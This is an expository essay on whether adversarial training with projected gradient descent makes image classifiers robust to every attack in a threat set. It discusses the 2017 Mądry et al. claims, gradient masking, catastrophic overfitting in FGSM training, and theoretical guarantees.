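# Does training against projected-gradient attacks make a network robust to every attack in the threat set?

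## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-studied case is image classification, where a neural network assigns an image to one of several classes. Someone who knows the network can often turn a correct answer into a confident mistake by changing each pixel by an amount too small to see. Adversarial training, a widely used remedy, uses an attack to perturb each training image in a way that raises the network's error, then trains the network on the perturbed image instead of the original. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the slope of the error uphill in small steps.

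In 2017 five researchers at MIT argued that projected gradient descent (PGD) comes close to the strongest attack of its kind, and that a network that resists it should therefore resist a far wider class of attacks. Nobody can try every attack on a network, so much of what researchers believe about robust networks depends on some version of that argument.

### The threat set and the training objective

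A claim about robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may do, because no classifier can withstand an attacker who may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The threat set is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to an input. For images, researchers most often let the attacker change every pixel by up to a fixed amount ε. A common choice for photographs is ε = 8 when pixel values run from 0 to 255, or 8/255 when they run from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 collection holds colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and consists of 3,072 numbers, so this threat set is a box in 3,072 dimensions, 16 units wide in each on the 0 to 255 scale.

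Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such boxes match real attackers poorly, but defend using them because the definition is exact and because a network that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. They also show why testing at random points cannot replace an attack. An attacker searches for inputs that make the system fail, whereas a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases.

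Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the worst case into the training objective. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. They replaced that with a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

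Here x is an image, y its correct label, S the threat set, δ a perturbation, and E the average over the data. The part in brackets is the inner maximum, the highest loss that any perturbation in S can cause on that image. Training adjusts θ to lower the average of these maxima.

This objective can guarantee robustness on individual images. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a value below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that the network gives the correct class more than half of the probability. If the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, no perturbation in the threat set can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. But the inner maximum is hard to compute because the loss can have a great many separate peaks inside the box. Carlini and his co-authors describe the exact worst case as computable in principle but usually not in practice, so training needs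 a substitute for it.

### How PGD works

PGD begins at a random point of the box around the image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, that is, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that pixel changed slightly. It then moves each pixel by a fixed step size α in whichever direction raises the loss. Where a pixel has left the box, a projection, written Π, puts it back at the nearest permitted value. Then the cycle repeats:

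x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the original image. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 14 units, so a pixel that starts at one edge of the box cannot quite reach the opposite edge, 16 units away. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3.

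The random start guards against a problem that the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes. Training can produce a loss surface that is shallow exactly at the training images and steep close by, and the gradient would then give little useful information to an attack that always started at the image itself. An attacker can also run PGD again from a new random point (a restart) and keep the best result. Mądry and his co-authors saw no benefit in several restarts per image during training, since each image gets a new random start on each pass over the data.

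PGD returns one perturbation and the loss at that point, no matter how many steps and restarts it runs. That loss is a lower bound on the inner maximum, which may be higher. The tutorial also covers exact solvers, which compute the inner maximum itself, and relaxations, which are simpler problems whose solutions bound it from above.

### PGD on a one-dimensional example

A toy problem shows how PGD can miss. Let the perturbation be a single number d between −1 and 1, with d = 0 the unperturbed input. Write relu(z) for the function that returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, a basic building block of neural networks. Suppose the score in favour of a wrong answer is

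h(d) = 0.5·relu(−d) + 4·relu(d − 0.8)

and the network misclassifies the input when h exceeds 0.6. To the left of zero the score climbs gently, up to 0.5 at d = −1. Between 0 and 0.8 it is flat at zero. Beyond 0.8 it shoots up and reaches a height of 0.8 at d = 1. Only values of d above 0.95 do any harm, and they make up one fortieth of the threat set.

Suppose we run PGD on h with a step size of 0.1. From d = −0.3, the slope points left, so PGD reaches −1 in seven steps and the projection keeps it there, at a harmless score of 0.5. From d = 0.4, the gradient is zero, so PGD never moves. From d = 0.85, the slope points right, so PGD steps to 0.95 and then to 1.05, which the projection brings back to 1, where the network misclassifies the input.

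| Random start | Share of starts | PGD ends at | Final score h | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 50% | d = −1 | 0.5 | no |
| between 0 and 0.8 | 40% | where it started | 0 | no |
| above 0.8 | 10% | d = 1 | 0.8 | yes |

A single run misses the high peak nine times in ten. Twenty restarts all miss with probability 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%, and a hundred restarts would almost never all miss. But the 10% is only illustrative. If only one start in a million led to the high peak, even 100,000 restarts would miss it about nine times in ten. Mądry and his co-authors ran that many per image in their study of the loss surface. A version of PGD that always started from d = 0 would miss the peak every time.

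The function is hand-made, and training may never produce such a shape in a real network. Whether it does is a matter for experiment.

### What the 2017 paper claimed

The restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran ended at many different points of the box but at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They compared this limit on the attacker's information to the limit on computing time in modern cryptography, where security is guaranteed only against attackers with limited computing time. They reasoned that their limit excludes little that anyone does in practice, because practitioners solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning with gradients.

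In the same passage, they made the wider claim that a network trained to resist PGD will resist "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". They added that their experiments do "not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima" with much higher loss, and suggest only that gradient methods have trouble finding them. In the toy problem, the peak at d = 1 is such a maximum.

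Three claims are easily confused here. A PGD-trained network is one trained on perturbations found by PGD, and a first-order attack is one that uses only the network's outputs and their gradients with respect to the input. The first-order claim is that no other first-order attack does much better than PGD on a PGD-trained network. The any-attack claim is that no attack anyone can run does much better. The no-perturbation claim is that when PGD finds no harmful perturbation in the threat set, none exists.

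Mądry and his co-authors made the first-order claim as a conjecture. They only partly made the any-attack claim, since "all current approaches" covers the attacks known in 2017 but not later ones. They did not make the no-perturbation claim, and their caveat about isolated maxima rules out reading the paper that way.

The toy problem shows how one of the claims can hold while the others are false. If the region that leads to the high peak is so small that only one starting point in a billion falls into it, the no-perturbation claim is still false, because the peak exists. The first-order claim holds in practice, because an attacker with gradients and an ordinary budget will not find the peak. The any-attack claim is false, because an attacker who reads the formula for h can see where it bends and check those points directly.

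Some of the paper's phrasing suggests the stronger readings. The abstract refers to a security guarantee "that would protect against any adversary", and the main text refers to "guaranteed robustness". That guarantee applies to the true inner maximum, and PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum. Mądry and colleagues call PGD the "optimal" first-order adversary in one version of the paper, but only "reliable" in the other.

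Later papers have often dropped the hedge. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018) treats PGD's universality among first-order attacks as a fact. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) presents it as shown and takes it to mean that a PGD-trained network is robust to any first-order attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the 2017 argument as one about finding the worst-case perturbation in the threat model and doesn't mention that the result is limited to first-order attacks, which brings it close to the no-perturbation claim. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stays closer to the source and limits its claim about PGD's reliability to the first-order setting.

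### Certified, true and empirical accuracy

Testing any of these claims takes three different measures of accuracy. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat set. It is the figure everyone wants and can rarely compute. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved robustness over the whole threat set. For the same network, test inputs and threat set, they always stand in this order:

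certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Suppose a network correctly classifies 87 of 100 unperturbed test images. PGD finds perturbations that make it misclassify 39 of the 87, so its empirical robust accuracy is 48%. A proof method certifies 30 images as robust, so certified accuracy is 30%. True robust accuracy is therefore between 30% and 48%, with 18 images that PGD could not break and the proof method could not certify. If a stronger attack then breaks three of the 18 and a tighter proof method certifies eight others, the range narrows to between 38% and 45%. The no-perturbation claim requires all 18 images to be robust, so the three new breaks refute it. They also count against the first-order claim if the stronger attack was first-order and breaking three more images in 100 amounts to doing "much better" than PGD.

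*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains that a certified figure holds however the attacker perturbs the input within the permitted distance, while an empirical figure holds for a fixed set of attacks. Comparing the two also checks the proofs, since an empirical figure below the certified one would mean that the proof or its code contained an error. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) tests its certified networks with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and finds the empirical figure above the certified one at every perturbation size.

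A measurement of a network's robustness can be accurate even if the network is not very robust. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. That is a poor defence, and they called it "far from satisfactory", but 45.8% may still be a nearly exact measurement of the network's robustness. It is exact if no perturbation in the threat set makes the network misclassify any more of the images. All three claims concern the measurement, so a network that fails on half its inputs is not evidence against them.

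The opposite case is a high figure that is wrong. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-tested a competition-winning defence that filtered each image through a second network before classifying it. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, with ε = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, the defence kept 75% accuracy against perturbations computed for the unfiltered classifier. When they ran PGD on the filter and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. They call the gap between the true worst-case risk and the risk measured with a given attack the network's obscurity to that attack. The filtered classifier's obscurity to the first attack was 75 percentage points. The dispute about the PGD-trained network is over its obscurity to PGD, which can't be determined from its accuracy against PGD alone. A network easily learns to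 do well against the attack it trained on, as *From adversarial examples to training robust models* warns, so the evidence has to come from other attacks or from proofs.

### What the attacker knows, and masked gradients

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters and any defence around it. A black-box attacker lacks that access, but may query the network and watch its outputs, or compute perturbations on a similar network and hope that they transfer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that researchers mostly test in the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. Carlini and colleagues add Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of security engineering that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence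 works. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not vice versa.

PGD is a white-box attack because it needs gradients, but it uses only a small part of what a white-box attacker may know. An attacker with the parameters can also analyse the network piece by piece, as in the toy problem. The first-order claim could therefore be true even if the any-attack claim is false.

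Gradient masking is the best-known cause of failure in gradient attacks. The gradient vanishes or is misleading, so the attack fails although harmful perturbations exist. Both problems occur in the toy problem, where the gradient vanishes between 0 and 0.8, and below 0 it points away from the harmful region. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines masking as a local gradient that does not usefully line up with the nearest adversarial examples. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) also counts gradients that are too noisy to follow, and notes that a defender can mask gradients without meaning to. Masking keeps the attack from finding harmful perturbations but, as Carlini and his co-authors point out, does not shrink the set of them.

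Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on a form of masking that the design of the defence itself brings about. They broke six of the seven completely and one in part. They also listed five warning signs:

- a one-step attack beats a many-step attack;
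- a black-box attack beats a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds harmful perturbations where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger threat set does not raise the attack's success.

The network that Mądry and his co-authors trained with PGD was one of the two defences that did not depend on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues noted that the original evaluation had included all five checks, and their own attacks did not overturn the reported figures.

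They also warned that the signs may not catch every case, and the toy problem suggests why. In one dimension, random sampling finds the masked peak quickly, because 100 random values of d include a harmful one about 92% of the time. But if an image has 3,072 values and harm requires ten particular ones to be in the top fortieth of their range at once, a random point succeeds about once in 10,000 trillion tries, and 100,000 samples would almost certainly find nothing.

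## Experiments behind the claim: the loss surface and the choice of training attacker

Mądry and colleagues based the first-order claim on an experiment. They took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each, and ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising. They did this for a normally trained network and a PGD-trained one. If the loss surface had a few high peaks among many low ones, most runs would have ended at a low loss and an occasional run at a much higher one.

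For each image, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without extreme outliers. The whole cluster lay at a much lower loss for the PGD-trained network. In a smaller set of 20 runs per image, recorded step by step, the loss rose at a similar pace in each run and soon levelled off.

The runs reached different local maxima. Their end points were about as far apart as two random points of the box, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the unperturbed image. So the box seems to contain many separate local maxima with almost equal loss. Mądry and his co-authors compared this to the common belief that ordinary training works because the many local minima of the training loss have similar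 values.

### What 100,000 restarts can exclude

Suppose a fraction p of starting points leads PGD to a much higher peak. The probability that all 100,000 runs miss that peak is (1 − p)^100,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.00003. Since no run produced an outlier, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to a much higher peak on that image.

This limit is weaker than it sounds, because in high dimensions a region can span most of the box's width along every axis and still fill very little of its volume. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a region that spans 98% of the width along each axis fills 0.98 to the power 784 of the volume, or about 1.3 parts in 10 million. The chance that at least one of 100,000 random starts lands in it is about 1.3%.

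These figures describe what is consistent with the data, which may be far from what is likely. A peak can be much smaller than the set of starting points that lead to it. In the toy problem, harmful values made up 2.5% of the threat set, but 10% of starting points led to them.

Five images are also a small sample. Even if they were a random sample and none had a hidden peak, up to about 45% of test images could still have one at the same confidence level.

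The experiment also used the same loss and update rule for every PGD run, so the runs' agreement does not rule out a higher loss from a different first-order attack. Gradient masking can also make the final losses cluster. If the loss were flat throughout most of the box, nearly every run would stay where it began, and the final losses would cluster at one low value. This is a possibility for the 2017 MNIST network, whose first layer had learned to threshold pixel values and so passes no gradient back to some of them.

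### Similar losses, different decisions

The same paper reports the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks under a range of attacks. The Carlini–Wagner loss in the table replaces cross-entropy with a measure of the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any wrong class.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
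| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| strongest PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| strongest attack transferred from another network | 95.4% | 64.2% |

On MNIST, extra steps alone lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, extra restarts alone to 90.4%, and both together to 89.3%. Using both caused about 390 more failures among the 10,000 test images. Excluding the 1.2% of images that the network misclassified without any attack, the number of successful attacks rose by about 70%. For the images that became failures, PGD's running time and starting point mattered a good deal, despite the clustering.

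The two findings are compatible because classification depends on a threshold, and a narrow cluster of losses can fall on both sides of it. In a two-class problem, the threshold is a loss of 0.69. If all restarts end with losses between 0.66 and 0.72, those below 0.69 leave the image correctly classified and those above it do not.

With more than two classes, the loss does not determine whether the network classifies an image correctly. Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. At p = 0.4 the loss is 0.92. If the other nine classes share the remaining 0.6 evenly, the network is still right, but if one of them has 0.5, it is wrong. An attack that maximizes the loss can therefore end at a point that is still classified correctly, even though another point with the same loss would be misclassified. The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids this problem.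 Attacks using it did slightly worse than those using cross-entropy in the 2017 tests, so the mismatch apparently did little to weaken PGD on these networks.

Averages over many images leave out even more information. For example, a network with a loss of 0.4 on every attacked image would give the correct class 67% of the probability each time and classify every image correctly. Another network with a loss of 0.1 on nine images in ten and 3.1 on the tenth would have the same average loss but misclassify a tenth of the images.

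*Geometry Is Not Robustness* gives a real but weak example of this. It compares two small networks trained with PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Their mean losses at the end of a PGD attack were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, and the paper contrasts this with robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. But the losses were measured at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so most of the contrast comes from measuring accuracy on a larger threat set.

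On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from seven steps to 20 lowered the network's accuracy by 4.2 points, and Mądry and colleagues found that other settings brought no significant further drop. The first-order claim therefore makes sense only if "PGD" means a long run, with restarts where they help. It already looks doubtful on the 2017 figures if "PGD" means a single run of the short attack used in training. Every attack in the table relies on gradients, either from the network itself or from another network, so the table provides no evidence about attacks that work in other ways.

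### Training on a one-step attack

Mądry and his co-authors also trained CIFAR-10 networks on the one-step attack FGSM. The wider network correctly classified 90.3% of unperturbed images, 95.1% of images perturbed by FGSM, and 0.0% of images perturbed by seven-step PGD with the same threat set. The corresponding figures for a smaller network were 87.4%, 90.9% and 0.0%.

If a network classifies attacked inputs more accurately than clean ones, it has learned something about the attack. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and a network can learn to use that information. Researchers call this label leaking. The 2017 paper attributes it to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, to which the network can overfit.

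In a variation on the toy problem, a network resists FGSM but fails against PGD. Let the harmful score rise from 0 at d = 0 to 0.8 at d = 0.5, then fall back to 0 at d = 1, with misclassification above 0.6 as before. FGSM starts at d = 0, where the score increases with d, and jumps to d = 1, where the score is 0 again. PGD with steps of 0.1 climbs to about d = 0.5, where the network misclassifies the input. During training, FGSM alone would never raise this network's loss, because it never lands on a harmful point.

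The transfer results show the problem even without PGD. FGSM perturbations computed on a separate, normally trained network cut the wider FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 53.7%, while perturbations computed on the network itself left it at 95.1%. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating a white-box attack as one of the signs of gradient masking. Against the PGD-trained network, the white-box attack was stronger, as it should be. FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.1% when computed on the network itself, and to no lower than 67.0% when transferred.

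### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training does not always end this way, and the cases where it works help explain the failures. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) wanted to make adversarial training faster. Training with seven steps of PGD per image took them 69 minutes, while training with FGSM took about 12. They trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several versions of FGSM at ε = 8/255 and tested each result against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

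A network trained on FGSM started from the image itself had 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Starting FGSM from a random point in the box raised this to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. A step of 16/255, which always carries the perturbation to the edge of the box, lowered it to 0.00% again. Training on seven-step PGD gave 50.69%. The failures did not show in accuracy on unperturbed images, since both networks that scored 0.00% under PGD still classified 85% to 86% of those images correctly.

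Wong and colleagues found that the failures happened suddenly. A reasonably robust network lost all its resistance to PGD within a couple of passes over the data, which they named catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the attack used in training, so its accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, where an ordinarily overfitted model would still do well. They could detect the collapse with a five-step PGD test on one batch of training images. When they stopped training just before it, the network trained with FGSM started from the original image kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was only 71.14%.

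Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed one such collapse closely in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They measured how much the gradient changes inside the box using gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradients at the image and at a random point in the box. Gradient alignment is 1 when the gradient points the same way everywhere and about 0 when the gradients are nearly at right angles. If the gradient is constant throughout the box, a single FGSM step finds the exact worst case.

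Early in training, this condition nearly holds. Alignment is about 0.85 in a randomly initialized network, and it was 0.95 shortly before the collapse. Up to then, PGD never reached an average loss more than 5% higher than FGSM did. FGSM was a good substitute for PGD, and training on it produced a network that resisted both attacks on roughly 40% of test images.

The collapse came around epoch 23 of 30, where an epoch is one pass over the training data. Within a single epoch, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had become twice as robust.

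A feedback loop may trigger this collapse, according to Lin (2025) in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*. Before the collapse, FGSM perturbations already lower the loss on a few training images, when they should raise it. Training on these abnormal images distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them, and the network collapses within a few iterations. In a run at ε = 16/255 with random starts, this happened at the ninth epoch. Lin also reports that penalizing such images prevents the collapse, which is better evidence for the loop than the timing alone.

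Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights had grown large. When they set that filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training perturbations more varied. FGSM started from the image itself moves almost every pixel by exactly ε, so the network may become robust only at those extreme values. In support of this explanation, they found that PGD perturbations lie further inside the box when the network under attack has collapsed than when it has not, as in the toy example.

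Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether a random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied. They forced the perturbations of ten-step PGD to the corners of the box during training, and the network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD, so variety was not essential. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. FGSM with no randomness and a step of 7/255 did about as well as the random-start version, with 45.35% against 45.60% when both used early stopping.

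*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a third account, in which success depends on recovering from overfitting. In its experiments, a network trained with random-start FGSM still overfitted after about 15,000 batches. A network trained with FGSM without random starts stayed robust when the researchers switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse.

None of these accounts predicts every case. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start FGSM collapsed to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%, though they did not repeat the experiment with other random seeds.

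### More steps and larger threat sets

The collapse would matter little to the claims about PGD if it affected only one-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion varied the number of steps and the size of the threat set. They tested every network with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. They justified the choice by citing the public contests for the 2017 networks, where similar PGD attacks came within about two points of the best entries.

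The table gives the mean and standard deviation of CIFAR-10 accuracy under that test over five training runs. GradAlign is a penalty added to the training loss to keep gradient alignment high.

| Attack during training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 ± 0.04% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10 ± 0.56% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |
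| two-step PGD | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 9.92 ± 14.00% |
| ten-step PGD | 50.04 ± 0.79% | 33.24 ± 0.52% |

Two-step PGD worked at 8/255 but became unreliable at 16/255, where the standard deviation across the five networks was larger than the average, which means that some networks collapsed and others did not. Two-step training was also unreliable on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. At ε = 12/255 it gave 14.30 ± 13.34%, compared with 38.32 ± 0.38% for ten-step training. Catastrophic overfitting can therefore occur with a multi-step attack.

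The perturbation size at which training collapses rises with the strength of the training attack. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to about 6/255 and random-start FGSM up to 9/255, while two-step PGD failed on some runs at 16/255. Ten-step PGD did not collapse at any size tested, up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. These experiments leave open whether it would fail at larger sizes.

A large threat set does not cause a collapse by itself. With GradAlign, FGSM training remained stable at 24/255 and even at 32/255, though the networks had little robustness at those sizes. At 32/255 the network classified 23.07% of unperturbed images correctly and 12.93% under PGD, while a network that always gives the same answer scores 10%.

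### What this implies for PGD

The loss that adversarial training lowers is the loss at the point where the attack stops. For each image we can write it as

loss in training = inner maximum − shortfall of the attack

where the shortfall is the distance between the worst case and what the attack found. This loss falls when the inner maximum falls, which is real robustness. It also falls when the shortfall grows, which is only a failure of the attack. The number that training reports is the same in both cases.

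The usual update treats the perturbation as fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at that point, without calculating how the change will affect the next attack. It does not aim directly at a shortfall, but the FGSM experiments show that a large one can develop anyway. The same equation applies to PGD, and a PGD-trained network could in principle have a loss surface on which PGD stops at harmless points. More steps make that harder, as the comparison of two steps with ten suggests, but they do not rule it out.

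The 2017 results give some evidence that the PGD-trained networks did not overfit to their training attack on a large scale. They lost about four points of accuracy to attacks with more steps or restarts than in training, while the FGSM-trained networks lost all their accuracy to PGD. Transferred attacks were also weaker than direct ones, as they should be. But PGD revealed the FGSM-trained networks' failure because it was stronger than the attack they had trained on. Most of the 2017 tests on the PGD-trained networks used versions of PGD, so they could have missed a similar failure.

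Training against a weak attack can also produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 with random-start FGSM and with PGD, then ran an exact verifier at the smaller limit of 0.1. It proved 96.8% of test images robust for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Accuracies under PGD at that limit were 97.53% and 97.66%, respectively, so PGD overstated robustness by at most about one percentage point. At 0.3, the limit used in training, exact verification was too large a calculation to finish in reasonable time.

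PGD can overestimate robust accuracy by much more on a larger threat set, even when a network has not collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran AutoAttack on the networks they had trained with FGSM and GradAlign. At ε = 8/255, measured accuracy was 47.58% under PGD and 44.54% under AutoAttack. At 16/255, it was 28.88% under PGD and 20.56% under AutoAttack, so PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts missed harmful perturbations on about 8 images in every 100.

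## What theory guarantees when gradient steps solve the inner problem

A network can pass even a long PGD test and still have harmful perturbations that PGD missed, and only a proof can rule these out. Mądry and colleagues wanted their objective to provide such a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on a condition that PGD cannot establish.

### The ln 2 guarantee

Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the inner maximum is below ln 2, or about 0.69, then p stays above one half throughout the threat set, so no attack within the set can succeed, whatever method it uses.

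A high enough loss guarantees a wrong decision. With K classes, a loss above ln K means that p, the probability of the correct class, is below 1/K. The other classes then average more than 1/K each, so at least one of them has a higher probability than the correct class. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 (ln 2) guarantees a correct decision, a loss above 2.30 (ln 10) guarantees a wrong one, and a loss in between allows either. With two classes, the two thresholds are equal.

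The guarantee also applies to averages. If the inner maxima of a set of images average 0.07, at most about a tenth of them can reach 0.69, so at least about nine in ten images are robust. If the average is 0.7, all of the inner maxima could be above 0.69, so no image is guaranteed to be robust.

The guarantee requires an upper bound on the inner maximum, but PGD gives only a lower bound. PGD can therefore show that the guarantee's premise is false, by finding a loss above ln 2, but it can't show that the premise is true. Mądry and his co-authors acknowledge in an appendix that PGD converges to local maxima and that they cannot compute global ones.

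### Linear classifiers, where one step is exact

For some models gradient steps do find the inner maximum. Take a linear classifier with two classes, and let s(x) = w·x + b be its score in favour of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which rises as s falls. A perturbation δ changes s by the sum of the products w_i·δ_i, to which each pixel contributes separately. With a limit of ε per pixel, the worst choice for pixel i is −ε·sign(w_i), which lowers s by ε|w_i|. The inner maximum is therefore

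ln(1 + exp(−s(x) + ε·‖w‖₁))

where ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The gradient of the loss with respect to pixel i is −w_i times a positive number, so its sign gives the worst direction in which to change that pixel. One FGSM step of size ε therefore attains the maximum loss. PGD attains it too, once it has taken enough steps to reach the edge of the box. For an image of 784 pixels with weights of size 0.02 and ε = 0.1, changing one pixel lowers the score by only 0.002, but changing all of them lowers it by 1.57.

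*Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2021) uses this exact solution to prove that adversarial training makes linear classifiers robust. It also notes that such guarantees are hard to obtain for neural networks, where the inner maximum is often very difficult to find. The derivation above doesn't carry over to neural networks because the sign of the gradient can change within the box, as it does in the toy problem.

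### Convergence to a local maximum

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved a convergence result for PGD on a two-layer network. The network has m hidden units that feed a single output, and it uses softplus, a smoothed version of relu. Its weights are random, as they are before training. The loss is the squared error, which they assume stays away from zero throughout the threat set, a ball containing every perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε. PGD starts at a random point in the ball and follows the gradient itself, whereas the 2017 version used only its sign.

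Let d be the number of input values and η the step size. If m is at least of order d^(5/2), and ε and η are small enough, then with high probability PGD comes within a distance of order √η of a local maximum in on the order of 1/η² steps. The proof shows that the gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so the loss keeps rising until PGD reaches the surface. The surface has no saddle points where PGD could get stuck.

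These conditions are far from practice. Ignoring constant factors, d^(5/2) is about 17 million hidden units for an MNIST image and about 520 million for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the permitted ε shrinks as the network widens. The assumption of random weights is an even bigger limitation, because training changes the loss surface, sometimes within a single epoch, as when FGSM training collapses.

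Even where the conditions hold, the result concerns a local maximum. In the toy problem, PGD often ended at such a maximum, d = −1, and the attack failed. Deng and colleagues address this with the 2017 experiment, since any local maximum is good enough if all of them have similar losses. They also show that smaller inputs make the local maxima cluster more tightly in their model, which gives some theoretical support, but again only for random weights. For a trained network, the argument still rests on 100,000 restarts on each of a few images.

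Checking whether PGD has converged doesn't help with this. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) measures how well an attack has solved the inner problem by

c(x̂) = max over x in the threat set of (x − x̂)·∇L(x̂)

where x̂ is the point at which the attack stopped. This is the amount by which the loss could still rise if the gradient stayed constant, and zero is the best value. In the toy problem it is zero at d = −1, and also everywhere on the flat stretch between 0 and 0.8. PGD fails at both.

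### A bound on the distance to the global maximum

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) compared PGD with the best possible attack. They studied two-layer binary classifiers with leaky ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by a slope α between 0 and 1. The threat set is a ball of radius ν. PGD maximizes a "reflected" loss, −ln(1 + e^s), where s is again the score in favour of the correct class.

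Write q* for the probability of the wrong class under the best attack and q for its probability under the perturbation that PGD finds in T steps of size η. The theorem is

q* ≤ 2q + 4ν²/(ηT)

The last term shrinks to zero as T grows. A successful attack has q* above one half. So if the wrong class still has a probability below one quarter after a long run of PGD, no attack covered by the theorem can succeed. Such a failure would then be the proof needed for the no-perturbation claim.

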